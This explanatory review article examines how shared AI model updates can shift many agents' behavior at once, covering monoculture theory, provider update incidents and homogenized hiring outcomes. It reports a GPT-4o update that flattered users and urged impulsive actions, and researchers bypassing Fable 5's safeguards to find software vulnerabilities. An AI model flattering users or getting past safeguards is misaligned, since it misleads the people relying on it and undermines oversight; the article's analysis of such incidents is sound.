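# Correlated behavior shifts when many AI agents share one updated model

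## Shared models, updates and correlated behavior

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone, such as buying supplies or writing code, and uses a trained model to choose each step. Training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies do it, so a great many agents run on a few models. When one of those companies changes a model, all the agents running on it may start to act differently at about the same time. Researchers and financial regulators have begun to ask whether such a change could disrupt a market or other system that would easily survive the failure of any single agent.

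Suppose 300 companies use agents to buy and sell packaging materials, and all the agents run on the same model. Sellers name the first price, and they set it high because buying agents accept a first offer in only about 20% of negotiations and haggle in the rest. The model's supplier then retrains it to be more agreeable, and the acceptance rate rises to 50%, although none of the 300 companies has changed anything. If only one company's buying agent developed this fault, the company would overpay for a few weeks, see that its competitors were paying less, and fix it. But when every buying agent develops the fault at once, the competitors overpay too, so companies can't detect it by comparing prices. Sellers also find that buyers accept high opening prices more often, which gives them a reason to open even higher.

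### Models, agents and updates

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that observes an environment and acts on it, often in pursuit of a set goal. In an agent built on a language model, the surrounding software adds tools, memory and ways to communicate. One example is Claude Code, the sample entry in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which explores a programmer's files, answers questions about them and edits the code. An agent's *base model* is the trained model that supplies its judgement, and the *provider* is the company that trains or serves the base model and can change it. Two agents with the same base model can behave quite differently, because each deployer (the person or company that puts an agent to work) supplies its own instructions, tools and data.

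A *shared update* is one change by a provider that alters every agent on the affected model at about the same time. How it reaches an agent depends on the name the agent uses to call the model. An *alias* is a model name that the provider can point to a newer version, and agents that use it then get that version without their deployers doing anything. A *snapshot* is a name for one fixed version. Deployers who use snapshots choose when to switch, so their agents tend to change on different dates, though a deadline for retiring the old version can cause many to change around the same time. A *silent update* is a change that materially affects behavior and that the provider does not publicly disclose.

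*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms with shared parts. It can do harm even without an update. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a common algorithm can lower welfare even when it is more accurate for any one decision-maker in isolation. If a screening model misjudges a job applicant, every employer that uses it may also reject that applicant, a pattern known as *outcome homogenization*.

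In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) include similarity among agents in the risks that come with large agent populations. Only well-resourced organisations can create cutting-edge models, so there are few of them, and if current trends continue, many agents will run on a small number of similar models. Hammond and colleagues describe the result as a network in which a few nodes have far more connections than the rest. Those nodes become critical points, and the agents connected to them share failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases. This structural argument does not establish how similar the agents are or how often their underlying models change.

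In game theory, an *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Haggling in the packaging trade could be one, since a buyer who starts taking first offers while others haggle pays more. When several equilibria are possible, the one a population has settled on is a *convention*, such as driving on the right. The definition of equilibrium does not cover a shared update, which changes many agents' strategies at once.

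### Being alike and changing together

The word "correlated" often describes either agents that respond similarly to the same case at one time or agents whose behavior changes together over time. Either can happen without the other. Agents running on one snapshot may behave almost identically for a year without any shift in their behavior. Agents that behave differently can also shift together. For example, a buying agent instructed to be tough might accept 5% of first offers while another, instructed to be quick, accepts 60%. An update that adds ten percentage points to both rates shifts both agents but leaves the gap between them unchanged.

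Most studies measure how similarly models behave. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. They estimated how each model's trades responded to the price gap, removed that part, and correlated the rest across all 21 pairs of models. The correlation was stronger between more capable models. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, although a sample of 21 pairs could easily miss a modest effect. If the result holds up, similar behavior is a poor guide to which agents an update would affect, because models from rival companies can trade alike, but an update by one company would reach only the agents that use its models.

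Agents can also act alike for reasons unrelated to a shared model. In *herding*, they copy or infer from one another, while a *common cause* can produce the same pattern without any copying. Reid and colleagues treat these as separate failure modes. Monoculture collapse occurs because agents on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs, whereas conformity bias occurs when agents reinforce each other's errors and reach a false consensus.

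Herding and a shared model update might both produce a sudden rush of sell orders, but the timing should differ. Herding spreads through a population as agents imitate those who acted first, whereas agents on a model alias change on the date of the update, whether or not they can observe one another. Hiding agents' actions from each other would therefore weaken herding but would not prevent a shift caused by an update. In a real market the two soon become hard to tell apart, because the updated agents move the price and everyone else reacts to it.

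### Noise in a large population

Large populations are usually steadier than small ones because individual quirks cancel. Correlation limits how far this goes. Suppose that each of N agents deviates from its usual behavior by a random amount with variance σ², and let ρ, the *pairwise correlation*, measure how closely the deviations of two agents move together, averaged over all pairs. The variance of the total is then N terms of σ², one for each agent, plus N(N−1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

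variance of the average = σ²[(1−ρ)/N + ρ]

The term with N in the denominator shrinks as the population grows, but ρσ² stays the same however many agents join. Ross and colleagues call ρσ² a risk floor.

The same fact can take the form of an *effective number of agents*: how many fully independent agents would produce the same variance in the average. For n independent agents that variance is σ²/n, and setting the two expressions equal gives

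effective number = N/[1 + (N−1)ρ]

With N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.3, the effective number is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.3), or about 3.3. The average over the thousand agents is then about as noisy as an average over three or four independent ones. Raising N to a million barely reduces the noise, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.33 here.

For the seven trading models, Ross and colleagues put the floor at 0.010, against a single-model variance of 0.021. That implies a correlation of nearly one half, or an effective number of about two however many such models are added. The correlation probably overstates how closely single decisions agree, because the researchers averaged five answers per scenario, which removed some of each model's randomness. Not all of the correlation is error, since two models that both respond sensibly to an analyst's report will also correlate.

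In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a simulation study of AI agents that manage people's savings, Kohli (2026) combines this estimate with providers' market shares and gets an effective number of about 2.0, however many clients the agents serve. Splitting the market among ever more and smaller providers would raise it only to 3.5. The result depends heavily on Kohli's assumption that 40% of the variation in agents' views comes from each client's own circumstances. At 90%, the highest share Kohli tries elsewhere in the study, the same formula gives about 12.

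### The size of a shared shift

The noise discussed so far averages out to zero over time for each agent. An update instead lastingly shifts the level around which the noise fluctuates. If one model serves a share s of the N agents and an update moves each agent it serves by d, the average across all agents moves by s × d, however large N is. In the packaging trade, every buyer uses the model and d is 30 percentage points, so the average acceptance rate moves by 30 points. If the model had served 60% of the buyers, the average would have moved by 18 points. If agents respond differently, d is the mean response among those affected, so an update that makes some agents tougher and others softer can leave the average nearly unchanged.

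Measuring ρ does not reveal s × d. Adding a fixed amount to everything an agent does changes neither its variance nor its correlation with other agents, so a researcher who measured ρ separately before and after an update could get the same value both times and miss the shift. Pooling the two records can make independent agents look correlated. Suppose the agents' noise is independent and an update halfway through the record shifts each agent by one standard deviation, σ. The shift adds a common variance of σ²/4, which gives a pooled correlation of 0.2, even though the agents are uncorrelated within each half of the record.

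Kohli simulated a temporary version of a one-provider shift by putting a five-day error into the return forecasts of every agent on one provider's model. The market's largest fall was 105 basis points (hundredths of a percent) when that provider served 80% of the agents, 67 when it served 40%, and 19 when it served 10%. The fall thus grew with s, but less than proportionally. Because Kohli wrote the error into the simulation, the result illustrates the arithmetic but provides little evidence about what real updates do.

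### How concentrated model use is

Public figures measure s only indirectly, because they are counts of people, clicks or money, not agents. Kohli cites a figure from the analytics company Statcounter that gives the largest provider 80.5% of worldwide chatbot usage in September 2026. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) explains that its data covers only visits that chatbots refer to websites, and excludes xAI's Grok, which passes on no referral data. Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots that month, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

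Other measures are much lower. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) reproduces Similarweb's estimates of web visits for October 2026, which give ChatGPT 56.6%, Google's Gemini 24.7% and Anthropic's Claude 11.7%. Fortune (2026) reported that the app-data company Apptopia put ChatGPT's share of the app market at 45.3% in early 2026, down from 69.1% in January 2025.

This disagreement affects shifts much more than noise. Using Similarweb's shares instead of Statcounter's raises the effective number in Kohli's formula only from 2.0 to about 2.4, because most of the correlation in the formula is common to all providers. But s drops from 0.8 to under 0.6, and the shift from an update drops with it. A provider's share is also only an upper limit on the share of agents an update affects, since providers serve several models and versions at once and an update may change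 only one. However, Kohli notes that several consumer products run on the same underlying models, so counting by product understates the concentration.

Kohli cites Menlo Ventures' figure that three providers held 88% of enterprise spending in 2025. Menlo Ventures is a venture capital firm that has invested in the industry. Better sources exist, at least for finance. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63% of the firms it surveyed ran internal workflows on external models. OpenAI's models were used by 76% of firms, Google's by 57% and Anthropic's by 35%; the figures overlap because many firms use more than one provider.

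The benchmarking company Evident counts uses instead of firms, which comes closer to s. It found that OpenAI's technology was behind a third of AI use cases at the world's 50 largest banks, down from half the year before, according to Computer Weekly's *Banks reduce reliance on OpenAI as strategies mature*. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives an older, official figure, with the top three providers making up 44% of all the model providers that firms reported.

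A newer survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority did ask about agents. About 100 British firms completed it, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised the results in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Some 80% of the firms had deployed agents. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and 81% of firms relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances that those systems were safe. 凤凰网 infers that one faulty supplier update could make trading systems at several institutions misjudge risk at the same time. For now, human involvement limits much of this risk. Only 2% of the firms gave their agents a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year.

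## How provider updates have changed deployed models

Providers change their models often. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) lists eight upgrades within two of Anthropic's model families between February and September 2026. Smaller changes are harder to count than announced upgrades, because outsiders mostly hear about them when one goes wrong and the provider explains what happened. The public record therefore overrepresents failures, and readers can't tell from it how often providers make changes that nobody notices.

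### The layers of a deployed model

When an agent calls a model, the reply depends on more than the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The provider may put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the agent's text. Smaller AI models called classifiers screen requests and replies and block some of them. Routing software picks the server, or even the model, that handles each request, and serving software on that server turns the model's calculations into words. A provider can change any of these without changing the model's name.

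*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to deployed models into three layers. The model layer includes new weights and quantization, which stores the same weights at lower numerical precision to save money. The system layer includes prompts, classifiers, routing, tools and the amount of computation a model may spend on a reply. The surface layer includes differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, the interface through which programs call the model. Abraham and Bucknall point out that governance rules mostly concern the model layer, although many changes happen at the system layer.

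The layer a provider changes partly determines which agents are affected. New weights affect everything that runs on the new version, whereas a system prompt written for one product affects only the agents in that product. A snapshot fixes the weights, but the provider may still change the prompt and classifiers used with them. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders verify that the weights, prompt and classifiers now in use are the ones it tested.

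### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard to measure disclosure. It has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety reports, plus four for hosts, the companies that serve other firms' models. One rater scored nine providers and seven hosts from public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores. Providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. Meta scored lowest with 8 and OpenAI highest with 23. Six of the seven hosts met three of the four hosting criteria, but only one, Together AI, disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model.

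All nine providers put a version or date in at least some model names, but only five documented a snapshot that a deployer could rely on to stay fixed. Two published which snapshot each alias currently points to. Eight kept a changelog, mostly for launches and prices, and only three or four (Abraham and Bucknall give both figures) used it to describe changes in the behavior of existing models. None of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using.

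The Chinese company DeepSeek has let developers call a model through the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024. Over nineteen months, that alias covered ten documented releases, about one every two months, and DeepSeek published release notes for them. DeepSeek had also offered a separate coding model under the name deepseek-coder, but with version 2.5 it pointed both names at the same new model. Agents that had run on two models then ran on one, although no deployer had switched.

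The scorecard covers what providers publish, so a low score doesn't mean a provider's models change more than others. To find out how much behavior changes, someone has to test a model before and after an update, or look back at what went wrong.

### New weights

In an early and much-cited test, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. Their best-known result, which *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites, is that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran each reply exactly as it came, and the June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks that stop it from running. A person copying out the code would hardly notice the change, but an agent that ran the replies unedited would have failed nine times in ten.

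Chishti and colleagues also tested seven Claude models on 25 coding prompts. A database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every check one day and failed a check for safe text encoding the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change in Anthropic's infrastructure, but chance is at least as likely an explanation, because they ran each prompt only three to five times and identical prompts sometimes passed on one run and failed on another.

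The best-documented change in weights is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

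OpenAI's checks before launch had mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the launch process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI also didn't announce the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, which was the quickest way to limit the harm even though the fault was in the model itself. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took around 24 hours. The fault lasted four or five days in total.

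According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, though not all of them used GPT-4o. Most were presumably people chatting, not agents acting for someone. The case still resembles that of the retrained buying agents in the packaging trade. It shows that a provider can accidentally make a very widely used model more agreeable within about a day. But OpenAI did not publish how much more agreeable the model became, so the update's reach is roughly known, while the size of the shift, d, is almost entirely unknown.

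### Faults in serving and product settings

New weights change the model for everyone who gets them, but a fault in serving can affect only some requests. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs degraded replies from Claude, which Anthropic then served to millions of users on several kinds of hardware. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the first bug began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.

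Misrouting affected some users much more than others. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so follow-ups to a misrouted request tended to go to the wrong server too. Misrouting was much rarer for deployers who reached the same model through Amazon's cloud, where it peaked at 0.18% of requests, or Google's, where it stayed below 0.0004%. Two agents on the same snapshot could therefore behave differently for days.

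The other two bugs came from changes on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code, and lasted from three days to about a week depending on the model. The other sometimes kept a model from considering the most probable next word. Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected one small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and suspected that it affected two others. The company began withdrawing the change from the three models on September 4 and finished on September 12 or soon after. It finished repairing the routing on its own platforms by September 16.

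Claude users began complaining in early August. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately linked them to the load-balancing change. Patchy faults do less damage at any one moment, but they are harder to spot and can last for weeks. The much larger GPT-4o shift took two days to recognise.

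A similar episode in spring 2026 came from changes to the software around the model, with no new weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three such changes. On March 4, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program seem frozen. It told users in the product and made the setting easier to change, but most kept the new default. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

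The second change, on March 26, was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning at every later turn. As Claude kept working, it had less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions, and it became forgetful and made odd choices of tools. The bug got through human and automated code review and several kinds of test before Anthropic fixed it on April 10. On April 16, the company added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. One test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

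These changes affected Claude Code, the desktop agent Claude Cowork and a toolkit developers use to build their own agents. They did not affect agents that called the same models directly through the API. Counting all the agents on a model would therefore have overstated how many were affected, and monitoring for new model versions would not have detected the changes.

According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, found that the agent had moved from researching first toward editing first. The reported symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, though Anthropic did not verify every claim. This finding is more relevant to correlated shifts than a benchmark score is, because it concerns the order in which agents acted, and an agent that edits before it reads will affect whoever shares the code with it.

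### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026, a government order forced many users off one model on the same evening. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research and dropped the policy after a backlash within hours of the release.

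On June 12 at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a US export control directive barring foreign nationals from both models. The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure must refer to people who had access, since the model had been out for three days.

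Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a different classifier screening requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. An agent that called Fable 5 could therefore get answers from two different models within one task, and this could happen more often in July than in June.

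Hua used the withdrawal as a natural experiment and recorded what dependent users did. Claude Code can add a line to a developer's work naming the model used. Hua collected public pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from the code-sharing site GitHub and followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days.

| Period | Share of pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|
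| June 9–12, Fable 5 available | 82.3% |
| June 12 to July 1, withdrawn | 0.9% |
| July 2–15, available again | 26.9% |

During the withdrawal, 74.6% of these developers' pull requests named Opus 4.8. Withdrawing one shared model thus moved most of their work to another, as expected when a provider offers an obvious second choice. The figures cover only work marked as made with Claude, so they exclude anyone who switched to a rival company. They also describe early adopters, who were bound to use Fable 5 heavily in its first days.

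Developers' return to Fable 5 was much less synchronized than their departure. They had no choice about leaving, but each could decide whether to go back, and Anthropic gave them some reasons to wait. The classifier was stricter, and many subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7 and had to pay extra to use it after that. Hua's data can't show whether developers stayed with Opus 4.8 for these reasons or because they were content with it.

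The switch had little measurable effect on results. Hua compared the 297 developers with 8,908 others who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests that developers merged (accepted into the project) within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers didn't slow down either, opening 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the withdrawal and 5.2 afterwards.

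The merge rate could have stayed flat even if the code had become noticeably better or worse, because few of these pull requests had outside review. In a sample of 2,019, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from another account. The flat rate therefore doesn't show that the two models acted alike. The study does establish that a provider can move most of a group of users from one model to another within a day, but not how differently their agents then behaved.

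A similar withdrawal could happen again. Lawfare described the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the US government's wider approach as a "de facto" licensing system, with an unpublished framework that left it unclear which models were covered. Deployers can't easily plan for a withdrawal if they don't know whether the framework covers their model.

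### What developers of agents report

Most deployers never get a postmortem and have to work out for themselves why an agent has changed. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations who build software engineering agents, then surveyed 80 more. They call one of the six main problems "change nothing, change everything", meaning that an agent gets better or worse because the provider has updated the model, even though the team hasn't changed its code, prompts or tools.

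Updates that improve a model can also cause problems. Developers often add rules and fallbacks to make up for a model's weaknesses, and these can hold the model back once an update removes those weaknesses. One interviewee said that such mechanisms had "turned into shackles". Another described moving a task to a small model that did it better, then switching again a few days later when an updated base model overtook it. In the survey, 67.9% of respondents rated it effective to separate the parts of an agent that will last from those that only patch a current weakness. Lyu and colleagues do not report how many respondents had problems caused by an update.

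The interviews also suggest why teams may be slow to recognise an update. One developer got different scores from two runs with the same model, version and surrounding software, and couldn't tell whether a failure came from chance or a design flaw. An update adds a third possible cause. Running the tests many times would help to tell these causes apart, but interviewees complained that running them on every change already costs too much. The interviewees were describing their own products, and 15 of the 20 worked at large technology companies. Smaller deployers probably have fewer ways to notice an update.

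Once teams notice, they respond at different speeds. One rewrites its prompts, another changes models and a third does nothing. A shift that begins on the same day for every agent should therefore become less uniform as deployers adapt, though the interviews don't show how long that takes. If it takes weeks, agents that interact every minute have plenty of time to react to the change before then.

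None of these records covers agents that trade or negotiate with each other, before and after an update. OpenAI described a model's conversations with people, Anthropic described its own faults, and Lyu and colleagues described the experience of individual teams. Hua came closest to observing a population of agents, but 69% to 72% of the pull requests from June 9 to July 15 went to the developers' own projects, where one person's agent seldom has to deal with another's. To see whether a shift disrupted an arrangement between agents, a researcher would need to know what each agent did, which model version it was running on and how the other agents responded. The provider, the deployers and the marketplace would each hold only part of that information.

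## How alike decisions become when they rest on the same model

A shared update can matter even when agents never interact, as long as they judge the same people. For example, if ten employers screen applicants with agents that use the same model, a change to that model can alter all ten decisions about the same applicant at once. Researchers know much more about how similar these decisions are than about how they change, and much of what they know comes from hiring.

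### Why separate firms choose the same algorithm

Employers often buy screening software from a vendor, which can spread the cost of building it over hundreds of clients. According to figures cited in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), over 90% of American employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. Competition for candidates also pushes employers toward the same software, since an employer with a less accurate method than its competitors will tend to lose good candidates to them.

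Firms can end up worse off when they all use the same algorithm, even if choosing it is the right decision for each of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for a simple market in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has the same true value to both firms, but neither firm can observe it, so each relies on an imperfect ranking from either its own recruiters or an algorithm. The two firms' recruiters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

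The drawback of sharing an algorithm falls on the firm that hires second, because it gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own recruiters would have judged the candidates afresh, and the firm could have hired their first choice unless the other firm had just hired that person. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two jobs to fill. The committee can hire the top two people from one meeting, or hire one and meet again the next day to rank the rest afresh. Under several common assumptions about errors, the second meeting is worth having.

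The table shows how this can trap both firms. The numbers are invented and give the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| Firm uses algorithm | 10.5 | 9.8 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. It gets 10.5 instead of 10.0 if the rival doesn't use it, and 9.8 instead of 9.7 if the rival does. But if both firms use it, each gets 9.8, less than the 10.0 each would get if neither did. This loss happens without any malfunction, shock or update.

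Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a case must exist whenever two conditions hold. One, a *preference for the first position*, requires that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the person ranked first on either list is better on average than the person ranked second on that list. The firm hiring second therefore prefers its own independent ranking to an equally accurate shared one. The other condition, a *preference for weaker competition*, requires that the second firm does better when the first chooses less accurately, because better candidates remain.

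To see why these conditions are enough, suppose a firm's rival already uses the algorithm, and let the algorithm's accuracy rise gradually from the recruiters' level. When the two are equally accurate, the firm prefers its own recruiters, because of the preference for the first position. When the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent, so two firms sharing the algorithm each do as well as a firm that uses recruiters while its rival uses the algorithm. By the preference for weaker competition, that firm would do better if its rival used recruiters too. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer to adopt it, but both are still worse off than if they had both used recruiters.

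The result depends on what kind of errors the rankings contain. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They also hold for three candidates if evaluators see each candidate's true value plus random noise from a normal or Laplace distribution. But Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case with 15 candidates and Laplace noise in which the second firm does better by reusing its rival's ranking. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

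The loss is also small in the paper's worked examples. With three candidates and normal noise it is about 4%, and with three firms each gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552, though more extreme cases can be constructed. The loss appears only when the algorithm is accurate enough for both firms to adopt it but not accurate enough to make up for the missing second opinion. The theorem therefore shows that sharing can do harm in ordinary conditions, but it gives little reason to expect the harm to be large.

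### Measuring outcome homogenization

Kleinberg and Raghavan count the cost to firms. The person who is turned down everywhere bears a different cost, and Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced a way to measure how often that happens. They take the observed share of people whom every decision-maker fails and divide it by the share expected if the decisions were independent:

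homogenization = observed share failed by everyone / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k decision-makers, and a "failure" can be a rejection or a wrong classification. A ratio of 1 means that people fail with all k decision-makers as often as they would if the failures were independent.

Suppose three lenders each reject 20% of applicants.

| How the lenders decide | Rejected by all three | Ratio |
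|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8% | 1 |
| Two share a model, one is independent | 4% | 5 |
| All three share a model | 20% | 25 |

Each lender's own rejection rate is 20% in every row, so no lender could discover the difference from its own records.

The ratio's maximum depends on the failure rates. Three lenders that share a model and each reject half of all applicants have a ratio of 4, while three that each reject 5% have a ratio of 400. A high ratio can also occur without any mistake, since every sensible lender might turn down an applicant who has no income.

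Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test whether sharing training data makes outcomes more alike. They trained sets of two or three simple models, each predicting something different about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models in a set learned either from the same records or from separate samples of the same population. Training on the same records generally raised the ratio across three datasets and four types of model, even though error rates hardly changed. There were exceptions, partly because few people fail everywhere and such small counts fluctuate. The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it.

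Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. In one test, the researchers built detectors for earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Detectors trained from scratch were more likely to fail on the same people than detectors built on CLIP, a shared image model. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suspect that CLIP's much larger training set kept its detectors from learning patterns specific to the celebrity photographs.

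In tests with the language model RoBERTa, the ratio was highest when the researchers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. Adjusting less than 0.1% of the model's parameters lowered the ratio about as much as adjusting all of them. Agents usually run on a base model that is adapted with instructions, with its weights unchanged, so the unchanged RoBERTa is probably the closer comparison. The comparison is still loose, because instructions can change a modern model's behavior far more flexibly than a small classifier can.

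### Rival products that fail together

Firms that avoid a common supplier may still make similar decisions. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with three rival products for each of three tasks. The tasks were identifying the sentiment of a text, the emotion in a face and the words in a spoken command. On all eleven datasets, the three products failed on the same input more often than they would if their errors were independent. On one speech dataset, their error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%, so all three would fail together 2.7% of the time by chance. They actually did so 12.9% of the time, nearly five times as often.

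Some of these joint failures must come from examples that are hard for any system. Toups and colleagues found more joint failures on faces whose emotion human labellers disagreed about, but also some on faces that nearly everyone read the same way. Difficulty would explain the whole pattern only if about a quarter of the examples were roughly three and a half times as hard as average. The other likely explanation is shared training data or components. The researchers couldn't test this because they knew nothing about the data or models behind the products, as Toups told Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023).

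On 656 photographs of skin lesions, the verdicts of two dermatologists were more homogeneous than those of two models. Replacing people with a shared model therefore doesn't always make outcomes more alike.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and compared pairs on questions both got wrong, so that agreement on right answers wouldn't count. On a leaderboard called Helm, where each question has three wrong options, pairs chose the same wrong one 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Even unrelated models would agree more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

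Models from the same company agreed more, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect like this in trading decisions, but they compared 21 pairs of models, while Kim and colleagues compared almost 2,500 on Helm alone. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. A firm that switches to the best model from another developer may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

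Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each ranked the same résumés for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Independent rankings would have left out only 0.3%, and a single shared model would have left out 75%. Some of the applicants left out may have been unsuited to the job.

### Evidence from hiring in 2026

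The 2026 hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues follows real applicants from one employer to another. Its data came from pymetrics, a vendor that uses online games to score applicants on traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. The data cover 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor trained its models on the game results of each client's current employees, and on average the models recommended against 41.8% of applications. Employers seldom considered those applications further.

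Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each decision were independent and had the average rejection rate, the figures would be roughly 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' more careful baseline, which uses each position's own rejection rate, was also significantly lower than the observed figure for every number of applications.

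People who apply ten times may be those who keep failing, which would inflate these figures. In a simulation that avoids this problem, pymetrics scored 939 randomly chosen applicants on 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But if they had applied to positions related to their real choices, they would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

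For contrast, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies, and found that the pattern of rejections was close to what would be expected if each company had decided independently. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters had made the résumés equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that lead employers to agree about real people.

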